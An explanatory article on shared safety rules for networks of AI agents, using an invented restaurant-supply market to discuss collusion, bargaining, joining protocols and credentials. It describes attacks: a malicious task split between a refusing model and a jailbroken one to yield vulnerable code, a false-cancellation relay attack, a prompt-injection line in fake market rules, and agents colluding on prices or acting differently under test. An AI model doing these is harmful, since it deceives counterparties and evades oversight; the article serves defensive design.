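# Shared safety rules for networks of AI agents: how agents join, how rules are enforced, and what happens when rules differ

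## What are shared safety rules for AI agents, and why are they needed?

Shared safety rules for AI agents are requirements and prohibitions that apply to agents with different owners when they interact. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools, takes in the result and plans again. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who is answerable for what it does. A network is any set of agents that can interact through a common medium, such as a trading platform or a messaging protocol. A network's rules may cap how much of a common service each agent uses, forbid certain dealings, or define what a field in an order form means. Researchers often call these rules norms.

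### An invented marketplace

Millgate is an invented online market where restaurants buy ingredients from wholesalers. Ten restaurants each run a buying agent there. One of them, the Lantern, has told its agent to keep the kitchen stocked as cheaply as possible. Okafor Produce, a wholesaler, has told its selling agent to earn the best margin it can. The Lantern and Okafor are principals, and Millgate's platform is the medium through which their agents meet.

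The Lantern must accept Millgate's terms, called the joining agreement, before its agent may trade. Millgate then issues the agent a credential, which is a signed statement that the Lantern is its principal and has accepted the rules. Other parties can check this credential. One rule limits how many queries an agent may send to the stock-lookup service each hour, and another forbids sellers to fix prices together. Millgate can enforce the query limit with a built-in constraint, since its servers can ignore any query over the limit. It can't block price-fixing this way, so it must rely on sanctions, which are consequences after a breach, ranging from a warning or a fine to removal from the market.

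Two complications can arise. First, a dishonest principal could register fifty agents under fifty names, either to collect fifty query allowances or to come back after a ban. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Second, the Lantern's agent may also trade on another market that has different rules, or none. It is then a bridge agent, which can carry messages and actions from one market to the other, and the two markets together form a mixed-rule network.

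So far, real commerce only partly resembles Millgate. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a selection of companies around mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately set agents to coordinate with each other. Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers within set limits, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

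### From social laws to language-model agents

The idea is much older than language models. In 1992 the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed "social laws" for artificial agents. A designer places these restrictions on every agent in advance, much as traffic law restricts drivers, so that agents need not negotiate each encounter. It is difficult to forbid enough to prevent clashes while leaving every agent some way to reach its goals. Later research on normative multi-agent systems stopped assuming that agents always obey. It studied agents that can break a norm and systems that detect and respond to violations. One branch of this research built electronic institutions, software environments that admit only the moves their rules allow.

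Language-model agents have raised the question again. Chopra's *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI* compares older systems with current ones. The older systems used formal rules and hard guardrails. The newer ones use natural language and soft guardrails, and their designers still think in terms of a single agent. The comparison is a list of paired terms with no data behind it, but it illustrates the practical problem that a language model can read a rule in plain English and can also misread it.

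Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, include shared rules in their definition of an agent society. Agents that trade and post across the open internet without a common protocol or a way to settle disputes are not a society by this definition, however often they interact. The definition is partly a choice of words, but it also reflects a substantive claim that aligning agents one at a time does not guarantee good behaviour from the population.

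### How agents that pass their own tests fail together

Reid and colleagues argue that even if every agent on Millgate passed its developer's safety tests, we would know little about the safety of the market as a whole, because some failures arise only when agents interact over many rounds, and question-and-answer tests will miss them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether the agents have the same objective and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

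Miscoordination is failure between agents that share an objective. Reid and colleagues illustrate something close to it with a coffee order for quantity 18 and delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means eighteen bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent books eighteen crates for 3 July. Both firms want the order to arrive, and neither agent has malfunctioned. Hammond and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in an experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. The models are old and the simulation was small, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating, except where agents have no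 time or no channel to communicate.

They are less hopeful about conflict, their term for any failure to cooperate between agents whose objectives differ but overlap. The agents reach an outcome that could be made better for someone without making it worse for anyone else. Conflict in this sense doesn't require hostility. One of their examples is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. On Millgate, the equivalent would be a buying agent that reserves every crate of tomatoes on Monday and releases most of them on Friday. More capable agents may make this worse, since they are also better at pursuing their principals' advantage.

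Collusion is unwanted cooperation. Okafor's agent and a rival's might each adjust prices daily, detect that the other always matches a price cut and usually follows a rise, and settle well above the competitive price without exchanging messages. Something like this seems to have happened at German petrol stations after they adopted pricing algorithms. Hammond and colleagues, citing a 2020 version of a study by Assad and colleagues, put the rise in margins at 28% where two stations competed and 9% across all markets with competition. Reid and colleagues, citing the version published in 2024, give roughly 36% for markets of two or three stations. The estimate evidently depends on the analysis, and the algorithms were not language models. The example matters for rule-making because the sellers profit at their customers' expense, so no seller has a reason to correct its own agent.

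Some harms fit none of these types. Hammond and colleagues also describe work by Jones and colleagues in which an attacker split a malicious task between two models. The attacker gave the hard but innocent-looking parts to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model. Together, the models produced the vulnerable code the attacker wanted 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. The weaker model had been jailbroken, so this is not quite a case of two safe models, but it still shows that testing the capable model alone would have revealed little of the risk.

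### A dilemma with ten agents

Much of the case for shared rules rests on the social dilemma, a conflict in which each party gains by breaking a rule but all of them lose if everyone breaks it. Suppose Millgate's stock-lookup service slows down whenever an agent floods it with queries. The agent's restaurant gains bargains worth 3, but each of the ten restaurants, including that one, loses 1 from the slowdown. If only one agent breaks a rule against flooding, its restaurant ends up at 3 − 1 = +2 and the other nine at −1. If all ten agents break it, each restaurant gains 3 but loses 10 from the ten slowdowns, ending up at 3 − 10 = −7. If every agent had followed the rule, each restaurant would have stayed at 0.

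| Agents in breach | Result for each restaurant whose agent breaches | Result for each restaurant whose agent complies | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2 | −1 | −7 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | −21 |
| 6 | −3 | −6 | −42 |
| 10 | −7 | – | −70 |

If *k* of the other agents breach, a restaurant ends at −*k* by complying and at 3 − (*k* + 1) = 2 − *k* by breaching. Breaching is better by 2 whatever the others do, so ten principals who each reason correctly all breach and end up at −7, when each would have ended at 0 if all had complied.

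A few well-meaning restaurants would struggle to fix this on their own. If four of the restaurants in the bottom row agree to comply, each gives up 3 but escapes four slowdowns, so it moves from −7 to −6. The six that stay out gain four times as much, moving from −7 to −3, and each of the four could still gain 2 by cheating. If only three comply, they gain nothing. Reid and colleagues reach the same view without a numerical example. They argue that if an organisation configures its agents to spare a common resource, competitors quickly extract more than it does, so the shared framework has to enforce the limit. In this toy case, a penalty above 2 that was sure to be applied would be enough, as would servers that refuse the extra queries.

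Millgate's agents meet every day, so in principle they can reward each other's restraint by holding back too. Repeated contact can also make overuse spread. Hammond and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which one agent's overuse led the others to increase theirs, which ran the resource down faster. Human communities have sustained fisheries and pastures for long periods, as the political economist Elinor Ostrom documented, but they did it with institutions such as monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that grow with repeated offences.

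### Why rules trained into a model are not enough

Developers already train rules of conduct into their models, but a trained rule covers only that model, wherever it is used. A network also needs shared rules that cover all its agents, whichever models they are built on. Shared rules come with arrangements that training does not provide, which Lee and colleagues say include what information agents can see, how disputes are settled and what happens after a violation.

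The dilemma shows why the first kind does not guarantee the second. Hammond and colleagues call an AI system aligned if it acts according to its principal's values and preferences, and they hold that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can together produce disastrous outcomes. An agent perfectly aligned with the Lantern in this sense floods the lookup service, because doing so leaves the Lantern better off by 2. Training the model to show more consideration for third parties would probably help. But how many queries an hour are considerate depends on Millgate's servers and on how many other agents are using them, which nobody knew when the developer trained the model. Pure conventions, such as the order of day and month in a date, have no right answer to train, because any answer works if everyone uses it.

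Okafor also cannot inspect the design, settings or running state of the Lantern's agent. So even if that agent follows an excellent trained rule, Okafor has no grounds for relying on the rule.

The best counter-argument is that many agents run on the same few commercial models, so their trained rules may already be shared. Some decision theorists go further and argue that an agent facing near-copies of itself should expect them to choose as it does. Its real options in the dilemma are then 0 (all comply) and −7 (all breach), so it should comply. Hammond and colleagues take this reasoning seriously as a route to cooperation between AI systems, but it seems too unreliable to support a market. Principals give their agents different instructions, which may undo the similarity, and a participant normally can't tell which model a counterparty runs unless the joining agreement requires disclosure.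 Agents that share a model also share its blind spots, so they are liable to make the same mistake at the same time.

### Who can act: three tiers

How much a shared rule can do depends on who governs the agents that interact. In an August 2026 report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents. The report does not commit the government to any policy.

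In the lowest tier, singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. If the Lantern has one agent for orders and another for menus, the two can still misunderstand each other, but the Lantern can deal with such problems itself because it sets both agents' permissions and can switch off either.

Millgate is an example of federated governance, in which several organisations run agents in a shared environment under one agreed framework. Each principal controls its own agents, while the framework governs interactions between them. The agreement covers obligations, liability and disputes, and the shared infrastructure includes common message formats, an identity system and monitoring of the whole market. The Lantern can't reverse a completed sale by itself or see whether the wholesalers' prices move together, but Millgate can detect such price movements and suspend the agents concerned.

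In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties and can't assume a common framework, as when the Lantern's agent looks for saffron on the public web. No one there has the authority to issue identities to all agents, order a shutdown or set rules for all of them. A principal can limit its agent's tools and tasks so that the agent can do little harm. Or it can take part in voluntary standards and the public registries that support them, while still treating each counterparty as untrustworthy by default. That public infrastructure is largely immature, and Reid and colleagues already see some evidence of fabricated identities on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents.

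An organisation's tier depends on where it deploys its agents, not on how capable they are, and it may change tiers without noticing. A help desk designed for human customers, for example, starts dealing with unknown agents as soon as customers send agents in their place. In the federated tier, either a mediating party, such as Millgate's operator, sets the framework's terms, or the participants write them together.

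## Who decides the rules, and what if the parties prefer different ones?

Rules can come from an operator's terms or a contract among the participants. Researchers have also tried having software search for a rulebook by testing many candidates in simulation, and letting agents develop conventions that no person wrote.

| Source of the rules | Who has a say | How a rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Contract among organisations | The organisations that sign | The signatories renegotiate |
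| Platform's terms | The operator, and members mainly through their freedom to leave | The operator issues new terms |
| Automated search | Whoever builds the simulation and chooses the score | Someone reruns the search or edits the result |
| Conventions among agents | Nobody formally, though the underlying model has a large influence | Enough agents start to act differently |

### Contracts and platform terms

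A contract lets each signatory object to a rule before being bound by it, and it makes a principal accountable for every promise. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent and its principal as a single actor, and holds that the principal's accountability grows with the agent's autonomy. On this view, the Lantern can't excuse a breach on the grounds that its agent acted on its own initiative.

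A contract's weakness is that it represents only the organisations that sign it. Wholesalers would agree on a date format, because confused orders cost them money. They profit from price-fixing, so they have much less reason to forbid it. A contract among wholesalers alone might therefore omit the rule that matters most to everyone else, even if every wholesaler is satisfied with it.

Contracts are also incomplete, however carefully lawyers draft them. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues imagine a retailers' trade association whose members promise that their agents won't yield to political pressure when choosing suppliers. An agent could probably infer from that promise alone that it mustn't drop a supplier for opposing an official's re-election. But if the official accuses the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent needs to know whether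 a court has confirmed the accusation, and perhaps whether the labour rules are in dispute. Hadfield and colleagues propose that the association set up a body to settle such cases, using either a human jury or software that predicts the jury's verdict and answers agents' queries immediately. Participation would be voluntary for retailers.

Platform terms can change much faster. If a new way of flooding the stock-lookup service appears on Monday, Millgate's operator can forbid it on Tuesday, while the members might negotiate for months. The operator also has some reason to protect restaurants from colluding wholesalers, because restaurants that feel cheated may leave. But that reason is weaker if restaurants have nowhere else to trade, and if the operator takes a percentage of each sale, higher prices also raise its income.

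Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that whoever revises the rules should treat a pattern of breaches as evidence that a rule no longer fits its members' values, and should consider minority values as well as the majority's. They would also let members breach rules deliberately, in low-risk ways and with a stated justification, to test whether the rules still make sense. The proposal has not been tested in an experiment. It would suit a rule requiring an outdated order form much better than a ban on price-fixing, because widespread price-fixing suggests that the market needs the ban.

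### Searching for a rulebook automatically

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to write rules for six language-model agents in a small simulated world. Two teams of three moved around a six-by-six grid for 40 turns, each collecting wood, stone and gems for its own building project. Each agent saw only the squares next to it. Every ten turns an "Overseer" removed the agent that had contributed least, so at most two of the six could survive. An agent could therefore help itself by hurting a rival, and the game allowed attacks and theft.

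Kumar and colleagues scored each run with the formula

S = max(0, 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*)

where *P* is the share of the projects that the agents completed, *V* is the share of agents alive at the end, and *C* is the amount of conflict on a scale from 0 to 1. The best possible score is 0.6, because the four removals cap *V* at one third.

The search began with a rulebook that encouraged sabotage and hoarding. In each round a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, received an existing rulebook with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and proposed an improved version. Software tried the new version in two simulations. It kept the version if it outscored the comparable rulebook already in the pool, or if the pool had nothing comparable. Three pools evolved side by side for 30 rounds and exchanged their best rulebooks every five. These are the averages over ten runs:

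| Rulebook | Score | Projects completed | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoarding | 0.000 | 26% | 100% |
| Hand-written: be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in a single attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 9% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% |

The evolved rulebook has seven rules in strict order of priority. The first is that an agent carrying something its team needs must deposit it at once. The next three are to stay ahead of the lowest depositor, gather when empty-handed, and head for whatever the team lacks most. Agents should also share any surplus, and broadcast a message only from a square with two or more needed resources. The last rule bans attack and theft, except by agents "directly attacked in the same turn". The stated reason for the ban is that less conflict protects the score.

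The improvement came from agents getting more work done, since agents under the hand-written rules already committed no attacks or thefts. Agents spent 62% of their actions on messages and gifts under the hand-written rules, compared with 0.9% under the evolved rules. This is decent evidence that specific, ordered instructions coordinate agents better than general virtues do, but little evidence that a search finds safer rules.

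The comparison also makes the search look somewhat better than it is. The hand-written rulebook consisted of three generic principles, and no human expert tried to write a specific one after watching a few runs. Kumar and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.5 as knowing the objective, but the prompt they print omits the scoring formula and states that there is no explicit winner. The productivity figure also doesn't fit the paper's description of the simulation, in which an agent gathers one unit per turn. With one removal every ten turns, the agents have 180 turns between them, but completing 91% of projects that together require 300 units would take about 273 turns. Either the simulation differs from its description or the figure measures something else, so the exact scores warrant some caution.

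The people who choose the scoring formula have the say in such a rulebook. This formula subtracts 0.2 for maximum conflict and adds 0.2 for 40 extra percentage points of productivity, so a violent rulebook with that much more productivity and as many survivors would tie with a peaceful one. Anyone who wanted to prohibit violence outright would have to fix that rule in advance and let the search vary only the others. The resulting rules are at least in plain English, so people can inspect them and remove any they dislike.

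### Conventions that nobody wrote

Agents can also arrive at shared rules without anyone designing them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had populations of 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. The software repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked a name from a list of ten letters. If the names matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise both lost 50. Agents remembered only their last five encounters, and nothing in their instructions indicated that they belonged to a larger group. Populations still converged on a single name with all four models tested, and with three of the models they did so within about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

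The agents' interactions favored one name even though nobody chose it. In a version with only the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance, so a developer who tested one new agent would find no bias. By the third encounter the figure was 56%, because the model responds differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Agents that have used M successfully tend to repeat it, so a small bias grows until the population settles on M.

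Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the rival name. The share needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the population had adopted. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48. Llama 3.1 populations dropped the weaker name without any committed agents. Experiments with human participants had suggested a threshold of about 25%. These percentages are no guide to a real market, because the models are now old and each population consisted of copies of one model. But the range is wide enough that an operator can't assume a large majority protects a convention.

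In the naming game, both players gain by matching and neither gains by cheating, so it models date formats well but most safety rules poorly. An agent gains by flooding Millgate's lookup service whatever the others do, and these results don't suggest that a query limit would emerge by itself. Wholesalers' agents might just as easily settle on matching each other's prices. An attacker could also use a Sybil attack to create a committed minority with little effort.

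### When each side prefers a different rule

Suppose Millgate's members want to keep mislabelled food off the market. Rule X makes the seller prove where each shipment came from, and rule Y makes the buyer check. Either rule works, but each puts the burden on a different party. Rule X is worth 4 to the Lantern and 2 to Okafor, while rule Y is worth 2 to the Lantern and 4 to Okafor. If their agents insist on different rules, most deals collapse and each party gets 1.

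Game theorists call this a bargaining problem. Both parties prefer either rule to a stalemate, but they disagree on which one. With these numbers, they can easily settle it by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives each an expected payoff of 3. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls such problems symmetric, because swapping the parties leaves the set of possible payoffs unchanged. Every impartial standard of fairness leads to the same coin toss.

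Asymmetric problems are harder. Suppose instead that rule X is worth 4 to the Lantern and 1 to Okafor, rule Y is worth 2 to each, and a stalemate is worth nothing.

| Outcome | The Lantern | Okafor | Total | Worse-off party | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule X | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Rule Y | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair coin | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Rule X gives the highest total, and rule Y is best for the worse-off party. The coin gives the highest product, which is the standard that the mathematician John Nash proposed. All three standards are impartial, so two principals who sincerely want a fair deal may train their agents on different ones and discover the conflict only when the agents meet. Impartiality still excludes some demands. If one rule gave the parties 15 and 10 and another gave them 1 and 11, no impartial standard would favour the second, and a party that insisted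 on it would be uncooperative.

Stastny and colleagues tested such clashes with small agents that learned by trial and error, years before current language-model agents. Each agent cooperated according to one standard of fairness and punished partners that departed from it. In one game the agents collected coins on a grid, and a score of 1 meant the best outcome by at least one of the standards in use. When one player pursued only the highest total and the other also cared about equality, the pair scored 0.12, partly because agents mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. But the clash didn't always matter. When the two players swapped standards, they scored 0.92.

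Their remedy is a "norm-adaptive policy". The agent has a list of acceptable standards and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following another standard, the agent draws again from its list, and it punishes only what looks like cheating. Giving the first player both standards raised the 0.12 to 0.91, and giving them to the second player instead raised it to 0.69. In a repeated version of the game in the table, coordination failed only when the two lists had no standard in common.

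A flexible agent is at a disadvantage against a stubborn one. If the Lantern's agent accepts either rule and Okafor's accepts only rule Y, they end up with rule Y. Each principal therefore has a reason to send a stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents reach no agreement. Stastny and colleagues also prove that no design can remove this problem. If both agents follow policies that nobody can exploit, but the policies are based on different standards, neither agent can do better than it would under its less favoured agreement. In the table, that means at most 2 for the Lantern and 1 for Okafor. The experiments also assume that each agent knows exactly what the other stands to gain, which principals often have reason to misrepresent.

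For safety rules, much depends on which options the list includes. The Lantern can safely be flexible about who checks a shipment's origin. But if its list also includes "no check at all", a seller whose agent accepts only that option will get it. The numbers in the table also cover only the Lantern and Okafor, not the diners who eat the food, so even a fair bargain between the two may be unsafe.

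### A short universal floor or many local rulebooks?

One response is to make some rules non-negotiable everywhere. In *AI Needs a Ten Commandments*, L. Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, argues for a short list of absolute prohibitions that all nations developing AI would accept. He gives five examples: humans keep ultimate authority over AI, and AI must not evade human oversight, deceive, cause harm or exploit the vulnerable. He argues mainly that ordinary people can recognise a breach of a short, absolute rule, whereas companies can negotiate their way around a long document. The bargaining results are another reason for such prohibitions, since an agent that is flexible about everything else can't trade away a rule that isn't open to negotiation. The prohibitions would also cover the Lantern's agent when it deals with an unknown saffron seller on the open web.

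The simulation by Kumar and colleagues mildly supports this position. The hand-written rulebook banned attacks, theft and sabotage, and agents never attacked or stole. Claude Opus 4.5's rulebook allowed attack and theft when "absolutely necessary", and some agents did so. The evolved rulebook allowed retaliation. This did no damage, but every agent followed the same rules, so none attacked first. Under another rulebook, "Aggressive Defender", the simulation ended in full conflict.

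A list of rules short enough to remember leaves out most of what a network needs. For example, "Do not cause harm" doesn't specify how many queries an hour are harmful. Reif also leaves collaboration between AI systems to the human supervisor responsible for each system, because such collaboration is objectionable only in some cases. That is a serious gap here, because the wholesalers who profit from price-matching would decide whether to allow it.

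Joel Leibo and colleagues defend a plural approach in a 2025 paper that compares society to a "polychrome quilt". They doubt that reasonable people would agree on a single ethics even under ideal conditions, so they want designers to treat disagreement as permanent and manage it. Communities would adapt the rules for AI to their own circumstances, and many overlapping authorities would govern instead of one. The case for local rules is strong wherever good conduct depends on local facts, as it does with a query limit. Mistakes are also easier to contain, because a bad local rule does damage in only one place and other communities can see the results.

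Even when groups set their own rules, there must be some way to settle where each group's authority ends. Hadfield and colleagues give the example of religious groups in the United States. Under the Constitution, these groups can shun members for immodest dress but can't physically abuse children. A higher institution decides how far each group's rules reach.

Pluralism is much less convincing when a network's rules allow harm to outsiders. If wholesalers ran their own market and tolerated price-matching there, their acceptance of the practice would not justify it to the restaurants. Even a well-designed local rule may not hold once networks with different rules connect. So it seems reasonable to reserve the floor for conduct that harms outsiders or can't be undone, and to leave date formats, quotas and cost-sharing to each network. Price-fixing meets that test, though it isn't among Reif's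 examples, and adding it to the floor may take a legal mandate.

### Agents that can read the local rules

A plural system works only if agents can find out which rules apply where they are. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that static documents such as constitutions aren't enough for this, because human communities keep revising their shared judgements. The essay for the Knight Institute calls the additional skill agents need normative competence. A competent agent detects sanctions, works out which of its actions caused them, and adjusts. For example, an agent new to Millgate might notice that the lookup service stops answering after the agent's two-hundredth query, infer an hourly limit, and check the operator's rules to confirm it.

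Hadfield and colleagues distinguish competence from normative compliance, which means keeping a community's rules even when a breach would probably go unpunished. They propose to measure compliance by counting the punishable acts an agent commits, caught or not, beyond those of an agent that follows the community's established pattern. The distinction matters for safety because a highly competent agent with no normative compliance would learn where Millgate's monitoring is weak and break the rules there.

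Competence also has a limit, which Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge in their mathematical definition. If the only way to learn a rule is to break it and suffer the sanction, even the best possible learner will sometimes break it. That is tolerable for a query limit, but not for a rule about declaring allergens, which an agent has to know before its first sale.

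## How does an agent join, and what does joining prove?

If an agent must know a rule in advance, the obvious time to give it the rule is when it joins. Joining can also produce evidence about the agent and its principal, though often less than it seems to.

### Electronic institutions

Long before language models, researchers near Barcelona, including Marc Esteva and Carles Sierra, worked out a detailed design for how agents join. It was part of their work on electronic institutions, which began in the late 1990s. One of the first things they modeled was a Spanish fish auction.

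An agent enters an electronic institution in a role, such as buyer, seller or auctioneer. The institution divides its business into scenes, such as registration, auction and payment. Each scene has a script that fixes which role may send which message at which point. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) describes the script as a set of "permitted speech acts". The agent sends every message to other agents through a governor, a program the institution assigns to it. The governor checks each message against the agent's role and the state of the scene, and forwards it only if the script allows it. If Millgate worked this way, the Lantern's agent would enter as a buyer. Its governor would forward a bid during an auction and discard one that arrived after the close.

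Duties and permissions belong to the role, so the institution can apply them to an agent it has never dealt with before. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) describes a vaccination service whose operator may not control the patients' and physicians' agents. Each agent takes on the duties of its role when it enters, and the service can limit how many agents hold a role.

Joining such an institution proves almost nothing about the agent. The institution doesn't need that proof to enforce its rules, because they operate independently of the agents' design. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats this independence as essential to coordinating autonomous agents. But a governor checks only the messages that pass through it, and only for what the script can express. Two wholesalers' agents could match each other's prices using only valid offers, or make arrangements on a channel outside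 Millgate. Language-model agents also write free text, whose meaning a script can't check. To manage these risks, Millgate has to know something about the agent and who is behind it.

### Discovery and proof of identity

Suppose the Lantern's agent applies to Millgate with the tools available in 2026. None of the main protocols covers the whole joining process, so Millgate has to combine several, some of which are still drafts.

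The two sides must first find each other, which they can do with Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for discovering agents and exchanging tasks with them. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version, A2A 1.0, followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Each agent has an agent card, a file at a standard address on its web domain. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields, which include the agent's name, version, skills and connection details. The name of the organisation that provides the agent and a signature are both optional, so a valid card can omit what Millgate most needs to know.

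If the Lantern signs its card, Millgate's software puts the card into a fixed format, computes a digital fingerprint of it, and checks the signature with the signer's public key. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for developers, explains that someone who tampers with an unsigned card can send calls to a different server, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the agent lacks. A signature reveals tampering, but an impostor can still make a false card and sign it with its own key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's blog post, therefore advises verifiers to decide which signers they accept, how they obtain keys and what happens when a key is revoked. The Lantern also needs such a policy, because without one its agent may join a fake Millgate.

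Next, Millgate sends the agent a random number, and the agent signs it with its private key. This proves that the applicant holds the key, but a thief could hold it too. Millgate must also connect the key to an organisation. IETF's *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), a draft, not an adopted standard, gives two main ways to do this. The applicant either changes a record on the web domain it claims, or shows that a public log contains its founding record. Control of a domain doesn't show that the applicant is the restaurant, since a fraudster can register a similar name. To confirm that it is, Millgate would have to check a company register and get a signature from someone with authority at the Lantern.

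Even perfect proof of an agent's identity doesn't show that the agent has authority to make a particular statement. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which agents scheduled meetings between a professor and students. In one test, a malicious principal falsely told its own agent that the other party's existing appointment had been cancelled, and the agent passed this on. The other agent took the message as enough reason to change its calendar, sometimes after noting that nobody had verified the cancellation. The attack succeeded in every run when both agents used GPT-5.4. It succeeded less often when one used Claude Opus 4.8, but the researchers had refined the attack on GPT-5.4.

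The recipient needed to know who was entitled to cancel the appointment, which a credential for the sender's name would not have shown. Ordinary software should have checked the sender's authority to cancel before the calendar changed. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) likewise favours trust mechanisms that work independently of the language model.

### Presenting and accepting the rules

Millgate now sends the Lantern's agent the rules, signed and with a version number. This step is risky because the agent is reading a document from a party it doesn't yet trust. A fake market could add a line telling applicants to upload their supplier contracts, and the agent might obey. Putting instructions in a text to hijack an agent that reads it is called prompt injection. The Lantern can reduce the risk by having a person read the rules first.

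The Lantern, or its agent, then signs an acceptance. None of the protocols discussed here has a standard step for accepting a network's rules of conduct, although A2A allows extensions that could include one. *ERC-8001* (Bryan, 2025) comes closest, specifying how agents on a blockchain agree to a joint action. One party posts a proposal, each participant signs an acceptance, and the action can run once all the required acceptances are present and unexpired. For Millgate, the signature should cover the exact version of the rules, or the parties may later disagree about which text the Lantern accepted.

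The signature shows that someone with the key approved a text, but not that the agent is disposed to follow it. A language model can easily write "I accept" whether or not it goes on to follow the rules. When it orders tomatoes three weeks later, the rules may no longer be in the text it is working from, while the Lantern's instruction to buy as cheaply as possible probably is. The model might also have misread a rule, or another agent might persuade it to make an exception. People break promises too, but a person who signs normally remembers signing and has something to lose. An agent has no such memory or stake unless its principal or the network arranges it.

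### The admission test and the credential

Millgate can learn more by testing the agent in simulated trades. An agent with a true breach rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 trades without a breach (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a clean result rules out rates much above 3% but not lower ones. An agent that places 50 orders a day could breach a rule more than once a day and still have a reasonable chance of passing. To lower the limit to 0.1%, Millgate would need about 3,000 clean trades. Even then, the calculation assumes that real trades resemble the simulated ones, that the agent doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test, and that the Lantern deploys the agent it submitted.

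Most existing checks do not test how an agent will behave. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines checks of an agent's token, media content, blockchain code, website and wallet. These can expose a fraudulent or insecure operation, but none tests whether the agent would respect a query limit. *InterSAGE* (2026) attaches signed credentials for an agent's skills and tools to the information that other agents receive when they discover the agent. This helps them check what it can do, but not how it will behave.

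If the agent passes, Millgate signs a credential. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), an agent's identity should bind together its operator, service address, model or software version, control of a wallet, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. The credential should record all of these, and Millgate would add the agent's role, the version of the rules and an expiry date.

### Why a test result goes out of date

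The version matters because a test covers one combination of model, instructions and tools. The Lantern's agent might pass on Monday with a single tool for placing orders. On Tuesday the Lantern gives it a web browser, and any page it visits could contain a prompt injection. On Wednesday the owner adds the instruction "never let a competitor get the last crate". By Thursday the company that supplies the model may have replaced it with a newer one, perhaps under the same name, so that even the Lantern doesn't notice. These changes don't necessarily make the agent worse, but each makes Monday's result weaker evidence of how the agent behaves now.

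*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) recommends reassessing trust after new model weights, a change of ownership or a security incident, and putting an agent on probation after a major update. Credentials that expire quickly force a reassessment at each renewal. Full re-testing after every edit would be expensive and would give principals a reason to delay security fixes. Millgate could instead run a short test after small changes and the full test after a new model or a powerful new tool. It could also insert test trades at random during normal business, which would make it harder to prepare an agent specially for the test.

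Re-testing on change works only if Millgate learns of the change. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a fingerprint of the software loaded there, a process called attestation. Millgate compares the fingerprint with the one from the tested version and refuses the agent if they differ. But if the model runs on its supplier's servers, the fingerprint covers only the Lantern's own program, unless the supplier attests its part too. It also doesn't cover text that arrives later, such as a poisoned product description. Hu and Rong also warn that such proofs "guarantee integrity, not alignment", so an agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful policy.

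When Millgate withdraws a credential before it expires, Millgate has to tell everyone who might rely on that credential. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026), an individual's draft proposal, applies the revocation lists already used for website certificates. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a prototype with a separate log of registrations and later changes, which others can audit. Either way, a wholesaler that doesn't check the latest list or log will keep accepting the agent. Credentials that expire sooner limit the damage but must be renewed more often.

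### Six grounds for trusting an agent

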